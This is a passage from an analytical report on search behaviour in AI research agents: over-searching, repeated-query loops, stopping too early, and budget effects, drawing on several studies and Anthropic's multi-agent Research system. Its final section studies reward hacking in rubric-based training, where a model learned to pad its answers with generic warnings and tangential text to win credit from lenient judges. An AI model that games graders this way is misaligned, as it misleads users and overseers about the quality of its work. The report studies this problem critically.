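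A few repeated calls might have been reasonable. When the agent's memory was nearly full, the software made it replace the contents with a summary, which erased the earlier search results. Repeating a call could then recover something the agent hadn't written down. But the memory limit doesn't explain why repeats multiplied as the reward fell.

Instrumental search doesn't explain the later stages of the collapse either, because the repeated calls earned no bonus and lowered the agent's score. Training may have first strengthened these calls because they appeared in successful attempts. If so, the habit began as a way to get the right answer and continued after it stopped helping.

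The agents are also unlikely to have searched more to inflate their output, since a repeated query adds no source to cite and most of these tasks called for a short answer.

A stopping failure fits the behaviour best, but the cause may be a loop rather than a misjudgement about whether the evidence suffices. Language models sometimes fall into loops when they write long texts, and an agent stuck on one query may be doing the same without having found enough evidence. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this before any reinforcement learning. When they gave two of their base models long conversations with many tool calls, the models' notes deteriorated, and the models either gave up early or began to repeat themselves.

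An experimenter could test whether the agent is stuck in a loop or misjudging its evidence by interrupting it after the third identical call and asking whether it has enough evidence. If it says no and then sends a different query, it was stuck but could judge its evidence. If it says no and sends the same query again, its judgement is the problem.

### How much searching an agent can do without

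Tongyi DeepResearch, the open agent that made 23 calls on average where DR Tulu made about four, can serve as a measure of how much searching is unnecessary. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, trained it further with a reward for finding the right answer economically. They first had it imitate its own most efficient successes and then applied GRPO, with this reward:

reward = correctness × tool efficiency × length efficiency

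A wrong answer makes the product zero. The correct attempt with the fewest calls gets a tool efficiency of 1, and other correct attempts get less the further they exceed that minimum. If the minimum is 10 calls, a correct attempt with 15 gets about 0.76 and one with 20 gets about 0.54. The length term scores the length of the model's text in the same way.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
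|---|---|---|---|---|
| xBench-DeepSearch | 71.3% | 79.0% | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| GAIA | 68.2% | 70.9% | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| BrowseComp | 41.0% | 44.7% | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.8% | 37.6% | 23.9 | 19.8 |

Calls fell by 17% to 58%, and accuracy rose on every benchmark. Additional training may explain the higher accuracy, so the results don't show that searching less caused it. But the agent hadn't needed 20 calls per question to reach its original score on GAIA.

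The savings were largest on xBench-DeepSearch and much smaller on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. Searching efficiently can also involve more searches. When Xie, Wang and colleagues applied the same method to a general model that had scored only 2.9% on BrowseComp, its calls rose from 26 to 47 and its accuracy rose to 32.8%.

If a reward compares each attempt with the correct one that searched least, a lucky guess may set the standard. SAAS has the same drawback. If one attempt at the Olympic medals question opens a single page that happens to be right, training will penalise the attempts that compared several sources, even though a reader should trust those more.

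Xie, Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the original agent's calls by changing only its prompt. Calls fell by 12% on xBench-DeepSearch, by 9% on GAIA and hardly at all on the other two benchmarks, and accuracy was lower on all four. Yet the later training showed that the agent could do without about half of its calls on GAIA. If it had known which searches were useless and made them only because they carried no penalty, it should have been able to drop them when told to. Unless the prompt was badly worded, the agent either couldn't identify the useless searches or made them out of a habit too strong for an instruction to override.

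## Searching for answers that do not exist, and stopping too soon

A search is most clearly useless when no source could answer the question. Xie and colleagues centered their study of over-searching on such questions and found that models often searched and then answered when they should have declined. In other experiments, agents stopped with most of their permitted searches unused and the question still unanswered. A general desire for information might explain the needless searches, but it is hard to reconcile with stopping so early.

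### Questions without an answer

The benchmark that Xie and colleagues built has 1,188 questions, about half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones come in three types:

- questions whose answer nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup
- questions with a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay
- questions that leave something out, such as the capital of Georgia, which could mean the country or the American state

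The answerable questions are similar to the unanswerable ones in length and subject. Nine models attempted every question with and without a search tool, which let them send up to ten queries to a copy of Wikipedia. A judge model checked whether each answer was correct or, for an unanswerable question, whether the model had declined to answer. Pointing out a false premise or asking what the user meant counted as declining.

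Xie and colleagues measure cost in a unit they call tokens per correctness:

cost of a response = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

tokens per correctness = total cost of all responses ÷ number of correct responses

The weights roughly follow commercial prices. If an agent writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and runs one search, its response costs 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200. If half of such responses are correct, the average cost per correct response is 2,400. A correct refusal counts as a correct response.

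| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Correct refusals of unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correctness | 382 | 765 |

Search helped a good deal on answerable questions and made the models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Much of the drop in refusals comes from Hermes3-3B, one of the two smallest models, whose correct refusals fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Among the other eight, correct refusals fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. On questions whose answer nobody knows, those eight declined as often with search as without it. Even without search, they answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions, so search can't be the main reason they fail to decline.

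The retrieved documents made a much larger difference. When all the relevant documents indicated that a question had no answer, models declined to answer at least 89% of the time. When all of them seemed to support an answer, models declined less than 20% of the time. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer, since few people write pages explaining, for example, that tigers don't lay eggs.

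When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that declining was an acceptable response, correct refusals rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, cost per correct response fell by about a quarter, and correct answers fell by only 1.5 points. Evidently, the models had been answering some questions they could recognise as unanswerable, perhaps because they assumed the user wanted an answer. A desire for information wouldn't explain why permission to decline had this effect.

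### How long a fruitless search is reasonable

An agent can't know in advance that no answer exists. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance of one, and that each search would find an existing answer with probability 0.2. Every failed search makes an answer less likely:

chance that an answer exists after n failures = 0.8ⁿ ÷ (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

| Failed searches | Chance that an answer exists | Chance that the next search finds it |
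|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 1.9% |
| 14 | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.2% |

If a correct answer and a correct refusal both earn a reward of 1, and each search reduces the reward by 0.01, the agent should give up after 14 failed searches. If no answer exists, all 14 searches were useless in hindsight, but the agent wasn't wrong to run them because it didn't know that. If the agent had started with only a 4% chance that an answer existed, it shouldn't have searched at all.

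So the need to search depends on how much a model can work out from the question alone. A model that has learned that tigers are mammals can reject the question about eggs without searching. It may need to search for the World Cup question, because it has no access to today's date unless somebody provides it, and the tournament might have taken place since its training. Searching won't reveal which Georgia the user meant.

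Because Xie and colleagues define over-searching across many questions at once, their main measure doesn't separate reasonable searching from searching that continues after the model has enough evidence. They come closer in an appendix, where they cut the record of each correct response short after each search and had the model respond with what it had found by then. They counted the fewest searches that still gave a correct response as the number needed. Six models made 0.620 searches per question on average and needed 0.364. That is 70% more than needed, but only about one extra search for every four questions.

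This test still relies on hindsight, since a model that would have guessed right may have had good reason to check. It also combines answerable and unanswerable questions, and it leaves out every wrong response, including answers to unanswerable questions. Most models used more resources on those answers than on any other outcome, and we don't know how much of that use came after the model had seen enough to decline.

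### Reasoning, poor results and long conversations

Xie and colleagues conclude that over-searching is worse in reasoning models, which write long working notes before they respond. When they raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, tokens per correctness nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, and correct refusals fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. But the measure counts every token a model writes, so it would rise even if the model thought for longer without searching more. The search counts suggest the opposite. Among correct responses, o4-mini made 0.41 searches per question, half as many as GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason in this way. It also exceeded the number of searches needed by a smaller margin, 64% compared with 75%.

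The same problem affects the result for OpenAI's deep research version of o4-mini. It used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, 38 times as many as o4-mini with the ordinary search tool, and declined less often. Some of those tokens may have gone to needless searching, but a system built to read widely and write reports would use many tokens on short questions anyway.

Tokens per correctness also rose 3.6-fold when Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages. They attribute the increase to extra searches, which would be a sensible response to bad results. Correct answers fell by only 1.3 points and correct refusals hardly changed.

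In conversations of up to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini declined a final unanswerable question less often if the earlier questions had been answerable. If the earlier questions had all been unanswerable, its refusals held steady or rose slightly. Cost rose with conversation length in both cases, though longer conversations also give the model more text to read. The model seems to have continued its earlier pattern of answering or declining, which looks more like habit than interest in the subject.

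An experiment that counted searches provides better evidence that reasoning can make systems search for longer. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a simulator that wrote one document for each query. They could make the documents irrelevant, false or obviously untrustworthy. Twelve systems answered 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Each system could make up to 100 searches per question.

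OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially at higher reasoning effort. When the documents were irrelevant, they tended to decline to answer at low effort and to keep searching until they hit the limit at high effort. Most of the smaller open agents changed little, though DR Tulu was an exception.

GPT-5-mini sometimes searched too much even when nothing was wrong with the documents. At high effort it used all 100 searches in 32% of runs with fully reliable documents, compared with 2% at medium effort. It also gave fewer correct answers, 63% against 81%, because it often ran out of searches before answering. Its instructions told it to search in order to answer the question but didn't mention a limit, so it had no information that continued searching would prevent it from answering.

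These agents don't appear to have been stuck in a loop like the one at Salesforce. When results were irrelevant, GPT-5-nano put exact phrases in about half of its queries, up from 30%. When sources looked untrustworthy, the GPT-5 systems more often named a particular website or publication. Both changes suggest that the agents were still trying to answer the question. An agent that wanted information of any kind would have been satisfied with the simulator's irrelevant documents, which were well-written pages on other subjects.

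### After the evidence has arrived

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Human annotators had marked which documents bear on each question and which are sufficient to answer it, so the researchers could see when an agent found what it needed.

Most searches added no new evidence. Agents usually found the useful documents early, then made many more searches that turned up little. This later stretch was shorter in correct runs, where agents stopped soon after gathering their evidence. In incorrect runs, they found only part of the evidence or none, and kept searching for much longer without finding the rest.

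Much of this excess therefore seems to come from agents looking for information they haven't found, rather than gathering more after finding enough. An agent whose queries keep failing has much the same difficulty deciding when to give up as one with an unanswerable question. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches and got 74.1% of the questions right, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made a median of 33 and got 38.0% right. Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that stopping every agent at 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of its correct answers, assuming that stopping early wouldn't change those answers.

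Tongyi DeepResearch may be an exception. It ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its context filled up. Figures from Liu, Zhu and colleagues imply that in nearly two-fifths of those unfinished runs, it had already retrieved a document that was enough to answer the question. Those could be stopping failures in the strict sense, but each search result showed at most 512 tokens of a document, so the agent may never have seen the passage it needed.

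### Searches left unused

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, examined whether agents use additional searches when allowed more. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a search tool and a tool for opening pages, with a separate limit on each, and tested it on BrowseComp.

| Limit for each tool | Searches made | Pages opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
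| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% |

Raising the search limit from 30 to 100 added about half a search per question. The agent was wrong on nearly nine questions in ten, and on average it stopped with more than 85 searches left. Liu and colleagues say it stopped because it believed it had a good enough answer or was stuck, although it still had room in its context.

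A "budget tracker" shows the agent after each tool call how many calls it has used and how many remain. With a limit of 100 calls, adding the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. With a limit of 10, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, although the agent made only 0.6 more searches and opened half a page more on average. Much of that gain presumably came from the agent choosing its calls better.

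Besides the counts, though, the tracker includes opening advice on how to use tools at different levels of remaining budget, and every update repeats the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources." So we can't tell from the comparison whether the agent had been held back by not knowing its budget or by not having been told to use it. Testing a third version, with the advice but no counts, would separate the two explanations.

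Whenever the agent proposed an answer, Liu and colleagues also prompted it to continue, with a message that it had calls left and should explore other sources. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off. A run ended after the agent declined to use any tool five times in a row, so it could keep refusing free searches despite repeated instructions to make them.

Some of the searches the agent would otherwise have skipped were useful. In a more elaborate system, the agent planned its work and checked each proposed answer against the question. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, it got 18.7% of BrowseComp right. When it used the rest of its budget for new attempts and a judge model chose among the results, accuracy rose to 24.6%. Forcing an agent to take more turns also improved its answers in the ASearcher experiment.

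### Lists that are too short or too wide

An agent looking for one fact can at least recognise a plausible answer when it sees one. It is harder to know when a list is complete. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, tested this with 900 tasks, many of which ask for every item that meets some conditions. One asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The score for a list is

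F1 = 2 × correct items listed ÷ (items listed + items in the true list)

so both missing items and wrong ones lower it. Gupta and colleagues also sort the responses into four groups:

| System | Exactly right | Some items missing | Complete, but with wrong extras | Nothing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% |
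| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% |

The column for missing items shows the share left after subtracting the three published shares. Lists in that column may also contain wrong items. For o3 Deep Research, incomplete lists were twice as common as complete lists with extra items, and for the other two systems they were somewhat more common.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the missing items partly to agents stopping too early. But they scored only the final lists and didn't examine the searches, so they can't show how often an agent stopped early and how often it kept searching without success. One of their examples looks like giving up. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to hold all the data, said it couldn't open the file, and stopped. Gemini's agent ran into the same file, tried other sources and got part of the answer. In another example, which they label a stopping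 failure, GPT-5 Pro made a filtering mistake. It found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those who had held a particular professorship.

They describe the wrong extras as hedging, where an agent lists doubtful items to avoid missing any. They say F1 penalises this, but it doesn't always. Suppose the true list has ten items and the agent has found eight, with no wrong ones. Its score is 16 ÷ 18 = 0.889. Adding a ninth item raises the score to 18 ÷ 19 = 0.947 if the item is right and lowers it to 16 ÷ 19 = 0.842 if it is wrong. The expected score goes up if the item has more than about a 44% chance of being right, so an agent that wanted a high F1 score would include some items it thought were probably wrong.

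An agent can widen a list without any extra searching by adding guesses from memory or candidates it never checked. Checking them would often take more searching. Wide lists are therefore a form of inflated output, and they can accompany too little research as easily as too much.

### What unused searches say about appetite

An agent that wants information even slightly should keep searching when there is no penalty for doing so. The agent in the earlier illustration that valued each search at 0.005 would never have stopped if searching had carried no penalty. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after about 14 searches, with more than 85 left, on questions that it mostly got wrong. The unused searches might have satisfied a desire for information and improved its answers.

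Other things could have outweighed such a taste. The agent may have assumed it should search sparingly, since nobody had told it otherwise, or its training may have taught it to answer promptly. The reminders that calls remained should have corrected that assumption, but not a trained habit of answering promptly. Still, if the taste gives way so easily to such a habit, it wouldn't explain much over-searching.

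The result applies only to the models that Liu, Wang and colleagues tested, none of which had special training for web research. After reinforcement learning, ASearcher ran for more than a hundred turns. GPT-5-mini at high effort often used up its limit of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used little of the same limit. Those two experiments used different tools and only partly similar questions, so the gap between the models may be smaller than it looks. Still, some models might well have a disposition that others lack, since training can strengthen or weaken it. BrowseComp is also a narrow test, because each question asks for one obscure fact. An agent might give up on that fact but still be inclined to read widely on a subject with more to find.

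Poor judgement about when to stop could make an agent search too much or too little, even if it has no desire for more information. An agent that can't tell whether it has enough evidence will sometimes look up what it already knows, and at other times accept a wrong answer with most of its searches unused.

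## Anthropic's Research feature: over-searching in a product, corrected by instructions

Anthropic's Claude product includes a research agent called Research. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how early versions searched far too much and how engineers curbed this, mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions. In most of the earlier cases, researchers changed how much an agent searched by changing its training. If a few written rules can do the same, the over-searching probably doesn't come from a deep-seated preference, though Anthropic leaves out much of the information needed to be sure.

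### One question, several agents

Research divides the work among several agents:

1. A lead agent thinks through the question and saves its plan to a separate memory, because the software cuts its context short beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each a part of the question.
3. The subagents search in parallel. Each has its own context, assesses what its tools return and reports its findings.
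4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it can create further subagents or change its strategy.
5. Once it has enough, a citation agent goes through the report and the documents and works out where each citation belongs.

Over-searching can therefore start with a subagent that keeps searching after it has covered its part, or with a lead agent that orders another round the report doesn't need. If four subagents work on the street-lamp question and each makes five needless calls, that is 20 wasted calls.

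The design also lets Research read much more than a single agent could fit in its context, because each subagent starts with a fresh context and passes on only condensed findings. Tongyi DeepResearch, by contrast, often filled its context before it could answer.

### Fifty subagents for a simple question

Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with too many updates. The engineers built simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools, then watched the agents work step by step. They saw agents keep going when they already had enough results, write queries that were too long, and choose the wrong tools.

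Continuing to search after finding sufficient results looks like a stopping failure, although the engineers judged what was sufficient. Searching for nonexistent sources is harder to classify, because the classification depends on whether Claude's training gave any credit for reporting that a search had failed, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

Some subagents ran exactly the same searches as others. When the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The subagents duplicated work because they had no way to coordinate and their instructions were too vague to divide the task, whereas a single agent that repeats a query may well be stuck. The engineers had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources,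 and clear boundaries.

For the excess effort, they wrote rules into the prompts, because Anthropic had found that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task deserves. Applied to questions a councillor might ask about street lamps, the rules look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Agents | Calls per agent | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | What did the next town pay per lamp? | 1 | 3–10 | 3–10 |
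| Direct comparison | Which of two lamps costs less to run? | 2–4 | 10–15 | 20–60 |
| Complex research | Should the town replace its lamps? | possibly more than 10 | no figure | no figure |

Fifty subagents making only three calls each would make 150 calls, 15 times the most that the rules suggest for a simple fact.

The rules let an agent rely on its judgement of what kind of question the user has asked, rather than teaching it to recognise when it has enough evidence. This judgement is easier, and the agent can make it before searching. But a lead agent that mistakes a simple question for a comparison may make 60 calls where ten would do. An agent might also treat the lower end of a range as a requirement. Given "3–10", it might make two more calls after the first has answered the question. DR Tulu seems to have learned a minimum of four searches in much the same way.

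### What the extra tokens bought

Anthropic had reasons not to reduce searching for every query. With Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found the answers by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

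Anthropic thinks such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. The number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%.

Those figures don't show that any given agent does better by reading more. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared single attempts, whole systems or different budgets. Among the six agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran on BrowseComp-Plus, the most accurate made fewer than half as many searches as the least accurate. BrowseComp's questions are also hard, so the figures can't show how much extra tokens help on simple ones. Even on BrowseComp, switching to a better model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave a larger improvement than doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

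In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those averages, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so the 90.2% gain probably comes from using more tokens as well as from better organisation. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems make economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost.

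### A judge that looked at tool use

To compare versions of the system, Anthropic had a judge model score the results on five criteria:

- factual accuracy, meaning that claims match their sources
- citation accuracy, meaning that the cited sources match the claims
- completeness, meaning that the report covers every aspect the user requested
- source quality, meaning that it prefers primary sources to weaker secondary ones
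- tool efficiency, which Anthropic puts as "did it use the right tools a reasonable number of times?"

Completeness here depends on what the user asked for. This is a narrower requirement than the general call for comprehensiveness that lowered DR Tulu's average score.

Tool efficiency is the more unusual criterion. The judge that scored DR Tulu's reports had no record of its searches, whereas Anthropic's judge must have had some information about tool use. It gave scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade, but Anthropic doesn't say how much weight efficiency carried, so we can't work out how many needless searches would lower the score as much as one missing aspect.

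Anthropic presents these criteria as a way to evaluate the system, not as a reward in Claude's training. If that was their only use, the agents never learned from the scores. The engineers used the scores to decide which prompts to keep. They began with about 20 test questions, where a single failure changes the success rate by about five points, and used the judge to evaluate hundreds of outputs. They don't say whether the effort rules made any reports less complete.

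Human testers noticed a problem that the judge missed. Early agents tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. The engineers again added guidance to the prompts, which helped.

### What a correction by prompt can show

The amount of searching evidently depended on the instructions, as one would expect if the agents could search competently but didn't know how much effort a question deserved. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed disposition to create dozens of subagents regardless of instructions.

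Instructions could also have restrained a milder taste for information. Anthropic trains Claude to follow instructions, so an agent inclined to gather information might still respect a limit, just as someone who enjoys eating can keep to a diet. One could test this by giving the agent information without an order, such as telling it that earlier attempts had answered similar questions in four calls. An agent that had only misjudged the effort needed should then search less, while one with a taste for information would have less reason to, since nobody had asked it to stop.

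Anthropic doesn't report the number of subagents or calls before and after adding the rules, or compare two versions that differ only in those rules. The engineers were also rewriting tool descriptions, dividing tasks more clearly and making searches run in parallel, and any of these changes could have reduced wasted calls. Without details of Claude's training, we can't tell whether a reward for thorough answers caused the over-searching.

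Instructions do not correct over-searching in every agent. Tongyi DeepResearch made only slightly fewer calls when Xie, Wang and colleagues changed its prompt. This may be because the models differ or because the prompts were worded differently.

### One phrase, dozens of searches

Instructions can also cause over-searching. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes a more controlled test at Anthropic, on customer support rather than research. The testers added six faults to a clean prompt, one at a time. When they told Claude Opus 5 to "be maximally thorough", it made dozens of unneeded searches of a knowledge base. When they told it to verify twice, it looked up the order again for every refund.

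With Claude Opus 5.5, removing the planted faults lowered costs by 9% on average across the six prompts and raised accuracy by about two points. Martin attributes the higher accuracy to repairing three other faults, such as a pair of contradictory rules on refunds. He gives no separate figures for the thoroughness instruction, so the test doesn't show how much that instruction added to costs or whether any of the searches helped. But the instruction was the obvious cause of the extra searches.

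Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, warns that Claude Opus 4.6 may gather extensive context or pursue several lines of research without being asked, and that it has a strong tendency to use subagents. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that this later model delegates to subagents more readily than its predecessors.

These warnings suggest that the prompt is not the only cause. If two models behave differently under the same instructions, the difference comes from the models, and most likely from their training. Training seems to give each model a default level of effort, which instructions can raise or lower. That default might be a habit, a preference or a guess about what users want. Anthropic gives no counts in either guide, and some of its examples concern programming, so the guides don't show how often the newer models over-search when they write reports.

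Anthropic again recommends mostly changes to instructions. It tells developers to delete phrases such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" and to choose a lower effort setting if the model still does too much. For Opus 5, it suggests telling the model to delegate only large, independent tasks, or using software to cap the number of subagents.

### Limits in current products

Developers who build their own agents on Claude can now also set a budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of the tokens left for a task. The model's notes, its tool calls, the results and the final answer all count toward the budget. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, a model that writes 5,000 and then receives a 2,800-token result has 92,200 left. The budget is advisory, and the model may overrun it to finish an action. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a firmer limit, in dollars. Once a session reaches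 it, the software stops making new requests to the model and pauses the work.

We can learn much about the model only from advisory limits. An agent that finishes its research as the countdown runs low is adjusting its own behaviour, as some agents did when researchers showed them their remaining calls. If the software pauses the agent instead, it might otherwise have kept searching.

The same countdown can lead an agent to continue. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) recommends the highest effort setting and a budget of three million tokens for difficult search benchmarks, partly so that the model won't stop early. A single question may then involve more than 50 page fetches.

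Li also ran three easy questions under these settings with Claude Sonnet 5. The software allowed up to 10,000 searches, and the prompt told the model that running many was "totally fine". It answered all three correctly, with 11, 7 and 3 tool calls. It had answered the first question with four calls in an earlier run, so some of the 11 were probably unnecessary. Each call ran a short program that could make several searches, so the number of searches may have been higher. Still, the model used very little of its allowance. Three questions are a very small sample, but stopping so soon is hard to reconcile with a strong appetite for information.

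Google largely lets the customer choose how thorough the research is. Its April 2026 announcement, *Deep Research Max*, introduced one agent built for speed and efficiency and another, Max, built for "maximum comprehensiveness". Analytics Vidhya's *Google Deep Research Max* (2026), a secondary source, says the standard agent runs about 80 searches per task and costs $1 to $3, while Max runs about 160 and costs $3 to $5. A customer who picks Max has asked for thoroughness, so its extra searches aren't by themselves a sign that the agent wants more information or can't stop.

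OpenAI still relies mainly on the cap on tool calls that it offers developers. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports setting the cap at five and often seeing more than 100 completed searches. This is a single report, and a software fault may have caused the extra searches. Even if the report is accurate, it is weak evidence about the model's motives, because software presumably enforces the cap and the model's input may never have mentioned it.

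## Checklist rewards that lengthen answers without improving them

A length bonus could explain why both agents' reports grew in the Dr.Credit comparison. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a length bonus or the ability to search, and its answers still nearly tripled in length in one of their main runs.

### Training without a search tool

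The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with seven billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions, with 16 attempts at each question. Every question had its own rubric from a collection called RubricHub. A judge model marked whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

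During training the model saw only the user's question, with no documents to read and no instructions for calling a tool. Mahmoud and colleagues describe no search tool, so the model could write only from what it had already learned. They limited each answer to 2,000 tokens.

They ran the training with two judges. GPT-4o-mini was cheap but often too lenient. GPT-OSS-120B was stricter and agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on about 92% of criteria. The panel also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric. The last column below gives the change in GPT-5.4's overall rating, on a scale of 1 to 7.

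| Questions | Training judge | Growth in length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

In both subjects, answers grew more under the generous judge. By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria the model had newly earned credit for, up from 39% early on. Across all four runs, about a fifth of the wrong credits went to text that was merely on the right topic, so an extra paragraph can earn marks without meeting any criterion.

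This experiment is close to training a research agent without its search tool. It had no second model trained with search on the same rubrics, so we can't tell how much of the growth in a research agent's answers has the same cause. But answers can evidently grow this much without any searching, so longer output alone isn't evidence that a model wants more information.

### What the rubrics rewarded

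An inclusion criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease. An omission criterion rewards it for leaving something out, such as invented facts. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 questions into these two classes and several narrower categories. The table shows how often answers met these criteria before and after the medical training run with the stricter judge.

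| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A feature of style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All inclusion criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
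| Avoidance of something named | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All omission criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fitted neither class. Safety warnings improved most, and they are also the easiest way to earn marks, because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Specific statements improved much less. The model couldn't look anything up, so it had to know a fact already to state it.

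The imbalance in weight greatly affects the total score. The rise on inclusion criteria added about 13 percentage points, while the fall on omission criteria took away less than 0.2 points.

An invented example shows why this might lengthen answers. Someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the hidden rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, 18 for inclusion and two for omission. One attempt adds a paragraph on blood clots. Suppose the paragraph has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting an inclusion criterion that the answer had missed, and a 1 in 50 chance of breaking an omission criterion. Each criterion is worth 0.05, so

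expected gain = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

expected loss = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

Ten such paragraphs raise the expected score by 0.04, but on average only one of them contains anything listed in the rubric, and the person who asked about the ankle has to read all ten.

If the omission criteria carried five times as much weight relative to the others, the expected loss would cancel the gain. But a trainer first has to write omission criteria that catch the fault. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that one can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list all the ways it might be bloated, tangential or slightly false. DR Tulu's trainers tried to address this by adding negative criteria as faults appeared. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing that approach and different weights, but they tested neither.

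### Did the answers get worse?

In the medical run with the stricter judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel's average rating for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 after training, while its ratings fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness, from 5.91 to 4.82 for relevance, and from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness.

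Long answers were at some disadvantage in the comparison without the rubric, because conciseness was one of the five qualities that the panel rated before giving an overall score. The panel also had instructions to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. That standard is defensible, but another reader might prefer the fuller answer.

The factual ratings are also hard to compare across answers of different lengths, because the scale counts errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets 5 out of 7, and one with three or four gets 3. An answer with one minor error in 20 claims therefore gets a 5, while one with three in 60 gets a 3, even though the share of wrong claims is the same.

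Something like this may have happened in training. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each question through eight stages of the run. When answers met more inclusion criteria, they tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). So the model may have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Even at the same error rate, a patient may be worse off with more false statements.

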